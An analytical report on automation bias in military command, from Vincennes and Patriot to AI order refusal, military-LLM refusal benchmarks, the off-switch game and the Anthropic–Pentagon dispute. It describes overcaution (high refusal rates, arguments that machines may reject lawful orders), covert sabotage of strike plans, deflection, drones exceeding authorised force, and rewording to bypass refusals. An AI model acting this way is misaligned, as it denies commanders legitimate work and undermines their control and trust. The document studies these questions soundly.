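The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew recognised it as a regular passenger flight. One of them recalled that they had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling in the operations room about a commercial aircraft.

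The captain, Commander David Carlson, reached the same conclusion. The aircraft was climbing, it gave off none of the radar signals of an F-14, and it did not react when Sides pointed a missile radar at it. He did not tell Vincennes. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that a ship with Aegis had better information than he did.

Trust in the machine did the damage aboard a different ship, Sides. Carlson had independent evidence and had read it correctly, but he deferred to the reputation of a system whose data agreed with him. Nobody on Sides sent Rogers an objection to weigh. The brigade in the strike example could make the same mistake if it assumed that the division must know better because it has satellites.

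The task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, could not verify what Vincennes told him either, because he had no usable live data link. The second level of command therefore approved the engagement using the first level's account of it. U.S. Department of Defense investigators attributed Less's concurrence partly to his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis. Aboard Vincennes, Rogers practised command by negation, and Crist noted that this made him depend even more on his air-defence adviser.

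### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot, a U.S. Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, misclassified targets during the invasion of Iraq, unlike Aegis in 1988. Its batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

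The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. The system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The system's crew therefore believed they were the target, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The crew had no working independent source of evidence. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was working on its own. Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that other units had. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably lost power without the pilots knowing. When the crew challenged the aircraft and got no reply, the silence must have seemed to confirm that it was a missile. But the software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a missile, so the crew were counting the same fact twice.

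The Patriot crew also had little reason to suspect the classification. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* partly attributes the problem to the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats, not false alarms. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had declined.

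Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the board's findings, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. American investigators found no negligence. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the crew fired in perceived self-defence and within their rules. That finding is fair to the crew, but it also means a crew could follow every procedure and still destroy a friendly aircraft.

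On 2 April two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a U.S. Navy pilot flying back to his carrier in an F/A-18. According to *Army of None*, by former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, the system had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. A command post told the battery to bring its launchers to ready, intending only that it prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, nobody accepted a recommendation to shoot or had a chance to reject one.

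An eyewitness quoted by The Register (2004) described another scare, in which a technical representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst through a door shouting at the crew not to shoot. The representative, who knew the system well, evidently doubted it when the soldiers operating it did not.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets had been rare. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in every thousand for a missile, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong more than four times in five. Even a low error rate can make most alarms false when the enemy seldom attacks, but crews who had trained for heavy missile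 raids had learned to expect most alarms to be real.

SpaceNews reported that the board concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had more of a role in choosing targets. The board also called the system's performance a substantial success. A ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time, so a Patriot that waited for its operators to confirm every track might well have let some of the nine missiles through. The board also criticized the Pentagon. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes it as calling the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and reports that the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

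### Stanislav Petrov

The most famous rejection of a machine's warning was by Stanislav Petrov, and the account of it depends largely on his own memory. Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as the flare of rocket engines.

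In interviews many years later, including one with the *Washington Post* in 1999, he said he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also thought the Soviet Union had rushed the satellite system into service, and as an engineer he knew something about its weaknesses. Independent ground radars showed nothing, although real missiles would not have come within their view for several more minutes. He put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

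Petrov had most of what Rogers and the Patriot crew lacked. There was a second sensor, he knew the machine, and the reported missiles were far enough away that he could report a false alarm and then wait to see whether the radars contradicted him. But he was not protected from penalty. By his account, his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to keep the log during the alarm.

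The common claim that Stanislav Petrov saved the world is probably an overstatement, because his job was to report and other officers would have weighed the warning before anyone launched. His best argument for rejecting the warning was that the United States would not begin an attack with only a handful of missiles. If it had ever done so, the same argument would have led him to reject a true warning.

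### What experiments add

Case studies overrepresent disasters and near misses because nobody investigates ordinary correct decisions. Experiments can measure how often people defer to a machine, but few have tested soldiers.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) is the largest study on a military theme. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short familiarisation course could therefore make an officer *more* likely to defer. However, the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and they answered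 before today's AI systems existed.

For *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) watched army staff officers play a wargame at the U.S. Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team used Donovan, a planning tool built on the language model GPT-4o. Donovan's first plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan could not work. One member still defended it, saying "The machine said it was okay", and the delay nearly lost them the game.

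These officers had the evidence and had more time than Rogers. They noticed the flaw but still found it hard to abandon the plan. Starting from the machine's answer may have mattered more than trusting it, because every later idea began as a change to that answer.

A second exercise, on 1 July, was about a Chinese cyberattack. The students showed they could reject the AI's advice by choosing a much less aggressive policy than it first recommended. But they still made an error of omission, because neither they nor the AI brought up Taiwan, which the instructor thought was an obvious gap.

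Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. It comes from two classroom events, with no control group doing the same task without AI, and the model they used is now old. The first game is still a believable example of how a staff gets stuck on a bad plan.

### What the DASH trials measured

The most widely quoted numbers on AI advice come from the U.S. Air Force, which ran three trials in Las Vegas in 2025 called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The third trial produced the figures that War on the Rocks reported, 97 percent for machines and 48 percent for people.

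The Air Force's own account is more cautious. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who oversaw the work, as saying that machine recommendations were "up to" 90 percent faster than traditional methods. The 97 percent figure is for the best machine solutions, while the 48 percent figure is for the options that people produced, apparently both good and bad. A fairer test would compare the best solutions from each group, or the average ones.

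The Air Force scored the plans for "viability and tactical validity". Henley does not define this standard or say who applied it, how many plans they scored, or whether they knew which ones came from a machine. The software took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, so a valid plan was probably one that a force could carry out and that an experienced officer would find sensible. Meeting that standard is useful, but such a plan can still fail against an enemy who does something unexpected.

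Henley reports no test of whether operators would reject a bad recommendation. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (confident but false outputs), so operators had no errors of that kind to catch. One initially sceptical lieutenant came to trust the tools after finding that some of their outputs were "about 80% solutions". Her trust may have been well founded, but to find out, the Air Force would have had to give her some wrong plans and see whether she noticed.

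In the second trial, earlier in 2025, the software took roughly eight seconds to generate ten options, while people took 16 minutes to generate three, Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Some of the machine's options were not viable, which is what such a test needs. It might, for instance, pick a weapon with an infrared seeker for a target under cloud. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the machine generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, so the two figures must measure different things.

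Neither figure includes the time needed to check the options. An operator who spent two minutes on each of Claude's ten options would need 20 minutes, which is longer than the human teams took to write three of their own. An operator who checked fewer options, or checked them faster, would be less likely to notice the cloud. Someone given a finished plan also has to look for weak points that they would have learned about while building it by hand.

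### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake and disregard a machine that could help them. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft approaching. The officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to attack Pearl Harbor. More recently, according to The War Zone, a pilot in an American test of AI cockpit assistants switched his off before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Oktenli describes a common way this happens, in which a person sees a system make one obvious error and stops using it altogether.

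If machines are much better than people at a task, overriding them freely would be dangerous. Suppose a machine and a person each draw up a plan for the same problem, with independent chances of getting it right. Taken at face value, the DASH figures imply that only the machine's plan would be valid in about 50 cases out of 100, and only the person's in one or two. When exactly one plan is valid, it would therefore be the machine's about 97 percent of the time. In those cases, an officer who discarded the machine's plan merely because it differed from their own would nearly always make things worse.

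This is a strong argument for deference, and human judgement is indeed an unreliable standard. But the argument assumes that the machine performs as well in war as in the trial, and that the officer has no information the machine lacks. Petrov had a specific reason to doubt his system, as does an operator who can see that cloud covers the target. Disagreement alone is a weak reason to reject a good system's advice, but a fact the system has not taken into account can be a very strong one.

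### Why an override rate is not enough

Very different officers can reject a machine's advice equally often. This is a problem for an armed force that counts rejections to show that its people are in control.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are bad. One officer rejects 45 of the bad ones and 5 good ones. A second officer barely reads the recommendations and rejects 50 roughly at random, 2 bad and 48 good. Both have an override rate of 5 percent, but the first lets 5 bad recommendations through and the second lets through 48.

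If *p* is the share of recommendations that are bad, *c* the share of bad ones that a person rejects, and *f* the share of good ones that the person rejects, then the override rate is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Control depends on *c* being high and *f* being low, but neither can be determined from the override rate alone. The rate may fall because the software has improved or because officers have stopped checking its recommendations. It also excludes errors of omission.

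Working out *c* and *f* requires knowing which recommendations were bad, and in war people often never find out. If an officer rejects a strike and the vehicle drives away, there may be no way to learn what it was. Trainers can get around this by planting known errors among sound recommendations in an exercise with realistic time pressure, then recording how many of each the officers reject. Airport security managers similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see.

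The same gap exists for approvals. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The witnesses were critics of the technology and gave a warning rather than a measurement, but the record of Flight 655 supports them. The captain turned the firing key after his superior had concurred, and neither man had looked at the altitude.

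A log of approvals shows that someone approved a recommendation, but not how carefully they reviewed it. In the strike example, the log entry would be the same whether the brigade commander approved the division's recommendation in four seconds or watched the drone footage first. The log would be better evidence of review if it also recorded how long the officer had, whether they opened the underlying images, and what they consulted that the machine had not supplied.

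## When an AI declines an order

An AI system can also decline a person's order. For example, a language model might refuse a planning officer's request for a strike plan, or an armed drone might reach its target and not release its weapon. The right response depends heavily on the reason, but a machine may not give one, whereas a superior can ask a human subordinate to explain a refusal.

### Where a refusal comes from

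Suppose the division commander orders the strike on the suspected launcher, and the brigade sends an armed drone to carry it out. The drone reaches the vehicle but does not fire.

An AI may decline an order because it has reached a programmed limit. *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay by Arthur Holland Michel for the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies, gives the example of a weapon that does not carry out an order to destroy a target because many civilians are close to it. Such a weapon is applying an earlier instruction from whoever approved the limit, so the conflict is between two human decisions, not between the weapon and the commander. The force can prepare for this conflict by naming the officer who may relax the limit.

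The drone may also decline to fire because it is not confident enough about the target. Suppose its software estimates a 0.6 probability that the vehicle is a launcher. On an invented scale, destroying a launcher is worth +10 and destroying a civilian truck is worth −20. If *p* is the probability of a launcher, firing is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds, so at 0.6 the drone holds fire. A second camera angle might resolve the uncertainty, but arguing about the rules would not. The decision also depends on the two values, which people chose. If they had assigned −10 to destroying the truck, the threshold would drop to one-half and the drone would fire.

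A language model's refusal may come from its training. The developer shows the model many examples of requests to decline, and the model generalises from them, sometimes to requests the developer never considered. An officer cannot remove the refusal by finding and changing a line of code. The model may comply with the same request if it is worded differently.

The last source is the supplier's terms of use, a contract in which the customer agrees not to use the product for certain things. If the software can do a job but the contract forbids it, the refusal comes from the company rather than the machine.

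| Source of refusal | Who is behind it | What can resolve it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed limit | Whoever approved the rule | An officer with authority to relax it | Seconds, if the force has named that officer |
| Low confidence | Whoever set the threshold | Better evidence about the target | Seconds to hours |
| Trained behaviour | The developer, often unintentionally | Rewording, another model, or doing the work by hand | Minutes for a workaround, much longer for retraining |
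| Terms of use | The supplier | A new contract, another supplier, or a court | Weeks to months |

Different kinds of refusal can look identical to the officer who gave the order. An officer who reads "unable to comply" does not know whether to send a second drone, call the division or rephrase the request. A system that declines an order should at least report the kind of refusal, though a language model's account of its own reasons is not always reliable.

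### How often language models refuse

Trained refusals are the easiest kind to measure, because a researcher can send requests and count the refusals. The figures published in 2026 vary widely.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about what American law-of-war guidance, rules of engagement and ethics regulations require in a given situation. The highest refusal rate it lists is 1.7 percent. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) recorded refusal rates of up to 98.2 percent on 221 requests written by US Army veterans.

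Most of that gap comes from differences in the questions. Johns and colleagues removed violent content so that safety filters would not react to keywords, and a multiple-choice question about doctrine reads like an exam. FitzGerald and colleagues asked the veterans for realistic requests that a model might consider unsafe. Their 98.2 percent figure therefore describes hard cases, not how often a staff officer would meet a refusal in a normal day's work.

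FitzGerald and colleagues also work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military language models and benefits if general-purpose ones look unusable. But one of the company's own military models refused 96.7 percent of the requests, almost exactly the rate of the OpenAI model it was built on, so training on military material had evidently not removed the refusals.

Refusal rates vary widely between developers. DeepSeek R1 refused about 26 percent of the veterans' requests, Claude 4.5 Opus 45 percent and GPT 5.2 95 percent. These figures will not stay useful for long because developers have been replacing models quickly, but they show that a high refusal rate is a choice or an accident of training, not a necessary feature of language models.

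FitzGerald and colleagues separately counted deflections, in which the model gives a vague answer or changes the subject without openly declining. One model, MiniMax M2, deflected 21 percent of the requests. In a headquarters, a deflection could easily be worse than a refusal, because an officer who would look elsewhere after a refusal may mistake a vague answer for a complete one.

Even rare refusals can matter if they come at bad moments. Johns and colleagues found that refusals tended to cluster around questions about when troops may engage or how they must treat detainees. Terms such as "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some models' filters, even though the questions were about following the rules.

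*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and scored whether their plans complied with the law of war. Refusal rates ranged from 0.7 to 18.4 percent. The three closed commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused any scenario from the former Soviet region, although the violence was comparable. This pattern looks like sensitivity to the topic and is hard to explain as legal judgement.

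Across the nine models Li and colleagues tested, the rates of refusal and legal compliance have a correlation of about 0.7, so their conclusion that the two are completely decoupled overstates their results. The large commercial models refused more often and complied with the law more often, while the small models that fit on a laptop almost never refused and complied less than 40 percent of the time. The evidence does support the narrower claim that a refusal in a particular case is weak evidence that the request was unlawful. The small models raise a separate concern, because a unit that has lost its connection to headquarters would probably be using one.

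Models are much better at refusing to help with blatant crimes. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 requests for help in breaking the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused over 90 percent of the requests, and the best refused over 98 percent. The requests were undisguised, so a determined user would presumably succeed more often. So far, an army that wants models to refuse illegal requests has also had to accept many mistaken refusals of legitimate ones.

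### How a system could assess an order

Reacting to the word "engage" is a poor way to judge an order. Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, roboticists at Tufts University, proposed a more careful one in 2015. Their robot accepts a directive only if it meets five conditions:

1. The robot knows how to do the task.
2. It is physically able to do it.
3. It can do it now, given its other goals and their priority.
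4. The person's role gives them the authority to ask.
5. Doing it would not violate a rule or norm.

The failed condition also explains why the system declined. In one demonstration, a person told a small robot on a table to walk forward, and it objected that there was no support ahead. It walked once the person promised to catch it. In another, it declined to switch off its obstacle detection for someone who lacked the authority to ask. The authority condition may be the most useful one for an armed force, since an enemy might send a forged order.

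These conditions concern one directive at a time. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants a system to also consider the plan that the directive serves. Her model is based on guide dogs, which learn to ignore commands to step into traffic. She and Peter Stone divide the reasoning into five steps, which would go roughly as follows for the drone above the vehicle.

1. **Global objectives.** The drone has standing goals, which include carrying out its commander's orders and not attacking civilians.
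2. **Local objectives.** It interprets the current order, to destroy the vehicle at this location.
3. **Plan recognition.** It infers what the order is for. The commander wants to stop rocket fire and believes the vehicle is a launcher.
4. **Consistency check.** Its camera shows someone loading vegetables. Firing would not stop any rockets, and it would probably kill a civilian.
5. **Mediation.** It sends the picture and asks for confirmation, or offers to follow the vehicle. It declines the order only if that fails.

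A good junior officer would do much the same under mission command when the facts had changed since the order. A machine is most likely to go wrong at the third step. A guide dog needs to know little more than that its handler wants to cross the road safely, but a division commander may have intelligence that the drone's software cannot receive, or a plan that includes a deception. A system that infers the wrong purpose could raise an objection that is consistent with its information about the battle but still mistaken.

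### Declining to fire and acting against orders

Mirsky's category of disobedience includes actions that go well beyond declining an order. She ranks disobedience by how much autonomy the system has. At a fairly low level, a guide dog does not move when told to cross. At the next level, it pulls its handler away from an obstacle. At a higher level, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire.

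The military equivalents should not be treated the same. A drone that holds fire leaves its commander with nearly every option that existed before, including sending a different drone. A drone that leaves its assigned area to attack a target its software ranks higher removes those options and uses force that nobody authorised. A commander could reasonably accept the first departure from orders and completely reject the second, even if the software were right equally often in both cases.

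The distinction is less clear for defensive weapons, where holding fire against an incoming missile may do more harm than firing by mistake. Some actions are also borderline. If a missile destroys itself in flight after its camera shows a school, that is an action, but it reduces the force used, and most people would group it with holding fire.

Planning software can cross the same line without using any weapon. A language model may decline to write a strike plan. It could also write one but secretly leave out a target or deliberately make the plan worse, and officers would then act on it without knowing it had been changed. An open refusal is much easier for a headquarters to handle, which is another reason to worry about deflections.

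### The argument for machine refusal

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard make an unusually ambitious case for letting an AI decline orders. International law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They argue that if a machine can check a target faster and more thoroughly than a person, a commander will eventually have to use it and respect its decision when it declines an order. They compare this to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot who has raised the nose too far.

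In one design, several independent systems each make a single determination about an order. The machine keeps verifying the target and weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. It also checks for human failings behind the order, such as a desire for revenge or self-preservation.

Having the machine check for mistakes is plausible. Many targeting errors happen because someone fails to check something, and software is good at checking. The air-defence adviser aboard Vincennes, for example, did not compare the false reports of a descent with the altitude on his own console. Having the machine search for bad motives is far harder to defend. Grimal and Pollard would have it reject an order that complies with the law of war if it found human error behind the order, which gives the machine more freedom to disobey than an American soldier has. The drone would also have to infer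 a commander's state of mind from a short message, and wanting to protect one's own troops is usually a good reason to fire.

Countries differ on which orders soldiers may refuse. American soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful orders, while German practice requires orders to respect human dignity and serve an official purpose. Two allies that buy the same drone could therefore need it to refuse different orders.

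A less ambitious argument for refusal applies when nobody can reach the operator. Suppose an enemy jams the drone's radio after the brigade launches it, and a bus then stops beside the target vehicle. The commander gave the order without knowing about the bus and would very likely withdraw it. A drone that cannot decline will carry out the order anyway. Refusal in this case protects the commander's authority, which seems to be the strongest argument for allowing it.

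Even many opponents of autonomous weapons appear to accept that an AI should be able to refuse an illegal order. Holland Michel notes that Amnesty International objects to such weapons partly because they cannot do this, which implies that a weapon that could would be less objectionable.

### The arguments against it

Holland Michel himself is doubtful. He argues that preventing a person from breaking the law differs from enabling that person to comply with it. When a machine refuses an order for an unlawful strike, it prevents the crime, but the person who gave the order has still not obeyed the law. The better a system is at preventing such crimes, the less its operator exercises the legal and moral judgement that lawful use of the weapon is supposed to require.

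A fairly good reply to Holland Michel is that the civilians beside the target survive whether an officer or the drone stops the strike, and he accepts that the practical consequences may be indistinguishable. The officer who approved the drone's limit also exercised judgement, only earlier, much as a commander does in issuing rules of engagement. Holland Michel's argument is more persuasive as a prediction about behaviour. An officer who expects the drone to catch any unlawful order has less reason to look for problems before giving it. The drone will then be the only check, and a dirty camera could cause it to miss the civilians.

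The law of war permits force against legitimate targets but does not require it. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy who is half-dressed and unaware of any danger, but some soldiers choose not to. In *Programmed to Obey*, Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025) argue that this freedom to hold back is central to humanity in war, and that autonomous weapons would tend to use all the force the law allows. They grant, for the sake of argument, that such weapons might follow the law better than people do.

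A machine that declines exactly the unlawful orders will carry out all the lawful ones, including those that a person might have quietly not carried out. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that refusal will make autonomous weapons acceptable. A commander can reduce it by setting limits stricter than the law, such as a ban on attacking anyone who is retreating, but no general rule can provide for sparing a particular person for a reason nobody foresaw. This objection gives little support to letting the machine decide when to be merciful, because it concerns people's freedom to show mercy. It mainly supports keeping a person involved who can refuse.

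A machine can also refuse wrongly. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge in a footnote that the anti-stall comparison is less reassuring than it first appears. Airlines worldwide had to stop flying the Boeing 737 Max in 2019 after its anti-stall system malfunctioned and corrected pilots who had made no error.

An enemy could also exploit refusals. If a drone always holds fire when it counts five civilians near a target, an enemy who discovers this will try to keep five civilians there, or five dummies that look like civilians to a camera. Human soldiers face human shields too, and the law protects those civilians whether or not the enemy put them there on purpose. But soldiers vary, and some notice when dummies have not moved all day, while every drone with the same software will fail in the same way.

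### Asking instead of refusing

A system can obey an order, refuse it, or ask about it. The off-switch game, a simple mathematical model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, shows when asking is better.

In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*, which the robot does not know exactly. The robot can act and get *U*, switch itself off and get 0, or defer by telling the person what it intends and letting them decide. A person who knows *U* will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so deferring is worth max(*U*, 0), or E[max(*U*, 0)] on average. That average is never lower than max(E[*U*], 0), the best the robot can do by itself, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0.

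The drone's numbers fit this game. *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Firing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Refusing is worth 0.
- Deferring to someone who knows what the vehicle is would be worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The drone should refuse if the person is unavailable. When the person is available, a flat refusal gives up 6 points, because the vehicle is a launcher more often than not.

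Nobody on a battlefield has perfect information. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*, which beats refusing only when *e* is below 6/14, about 0.43. That looks like an easy standard, since a coin toss, with an *e* of 0.5, would only just fail it.

This is harder than it looks because people seldom make both kinds of error equally often. If *c* and *f* are again the shares of bad and good strikes that the person stops, deferring is worth 6(1 − *f*) − 8(1 − *c*). For an officer who approves everything, *c* and *f* are both zero, so deferring is worth −2, the same as if the drone had fired without asking. An officer who never stops a good strike must stop more than a quarter of the bad ones before deferring is better than refusing. An officer who sees only the drone's own classification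 and goes along with it will not stop that many.

The model also depends on the robot being uncertain. A drone that is sure the vehicle is a launcher has an expected value of 10 from firing and only 10(1 − *e*) from asking, so it has no reason to ask. Nor does a drone that is sure the vehicle is a truck. A drone that is certain but wrong will therefore not ask when it should. If the link is down, the drone cannot defer and must choose between firing, valued at −2, and holding fire, valued at 0, which supports letting a cut-off drone hold fire. The zero for holding is an assumption, and a generous one if a real launcher would go on to fire at somebody.

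### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When the limit is in a supplier's contract, the person who can approve an exception may work for the supplier. In 2026, the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, fought publicly over such limits with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". CBS News' *Anthropic sues Pentagon, Trump administration over "supply chain risk" designation* described Claude as the only AI model then authorised for classified networks, so the Pentagon could not easily switch. The two sides missed a 27 February deadline. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company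 a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

One conversation before the deadline became the best-known part of the dispute. The *Washington Post* quoted a defence official as saying that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. The official said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called that account false and said it had already agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. The two accounts conflict on what Amodei said and whether the limits would have applied.

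If the official is right, the Pentagon had a serious complaint. An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, and calling a company would refer the matter to someone outside the chain of command who had no duty to answer. If Anthropic is right, the example shows little about its actual terms, but it still shows why a military would want exceptions in writing before an emergency.

The broader objection is to a vendor having a say in military decisions, and it does not depend on the missile. Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* quotes a Pentagon official who said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that filed a brief on the government's side, argues that decisions about war should rest with officials who answer to the public, and objects to a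 company keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic replied that its two exceptions were narrow and had not affected any government mission.

A supplier's contract term resembles a coalition red card in that it withholds one party's contribution but leaves the commander free to use something else. It becomes a veto in practice only when the commander has no alternative. A contract also does not stop software from running. CBS News reported that the military went on using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks had failed. Unlike a red-card holder, a company has no officer in the operations centre and does not answer to an allied government.

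OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts also set limits, ruling out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon can work with those terms, it cannot be objecting to Anthropic's terms simply because they set limits. The exact wording, and who gets to interpret it, presumably matter more.

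Anthropic sued in March and received two rulings because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim".

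On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. An analysis by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains how both rulings can stand. The law Judge Lin applied requires the supplier to have a bad motive, and she found none. The appeals court held that the law it applied requires only a reasonable judgement that the product is a risk, whatever the supplier intends. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought both laws require malicious intent.

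The appeals court relied on two pieces of evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, which was a result of its training, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would breach its contract terms. Accepting "all lawful use" would have removed the contractual limit but not changed the model's training. Changing supplier does not necessarily reduce trained refusals either. In tests by FitzGerald and colleagues, GPT 5.2 refused about twice as many of the veterans' requests as Claude 4.5 Opus, though the Pentagon may well use specially tuned versions that behave differently.

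The court's concern that lives could be lost if a model stops cooperating during an operation is reasonable, and it applies to every language model that a force has not tested on its own requests. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a good reason to test any model before relying on it, but a weaker reason to single out one supplier.

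The exclusion remains in force while Anthropic seeks another hearing. The company asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

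The Pentagon is moving away from Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast migration to other models, including some that developers had tuned for military use. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two exceptions Anthropic describes.

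## When systems at different levels give conflicting directions

A refusal is fairly easy to notice because someone asked for something and did not get it. Two AI systems can also give a force conflicting directions while each works as its designers intended, as the division's and the brigade's systems do in the strike example.

### Why two systems disagree

Systems at different levels may have different data, and the raw data may be too large or too secret to share, so they exchange summaries. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, by Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and colleagues, describes a coalition in which each country's system follows its own secrecy rules and rules of engagement, and reports to a coordinating system in ordinary language. A summary can easily change "possible launcher" to "launcher", and its reader has no way to tell that the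 wording changed.

Two correct systems can contradict each other when their data are of different ages. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher at a crossroads at 10:00, the launcher drives off, and the brigade's drone films a truck there at 10:40. Both classifications are right, but a strike on the crossroads would hit the truck. The age of data is harder to see when systems have a memory. In another scenario from Richard and colleagues, a system keeps a task group's picture of the sea up to date from one watch to the next. It passes on its earlier inferences along with observations and does not mark which is which, so a guess made early in the morning could look like a sighting by noon.

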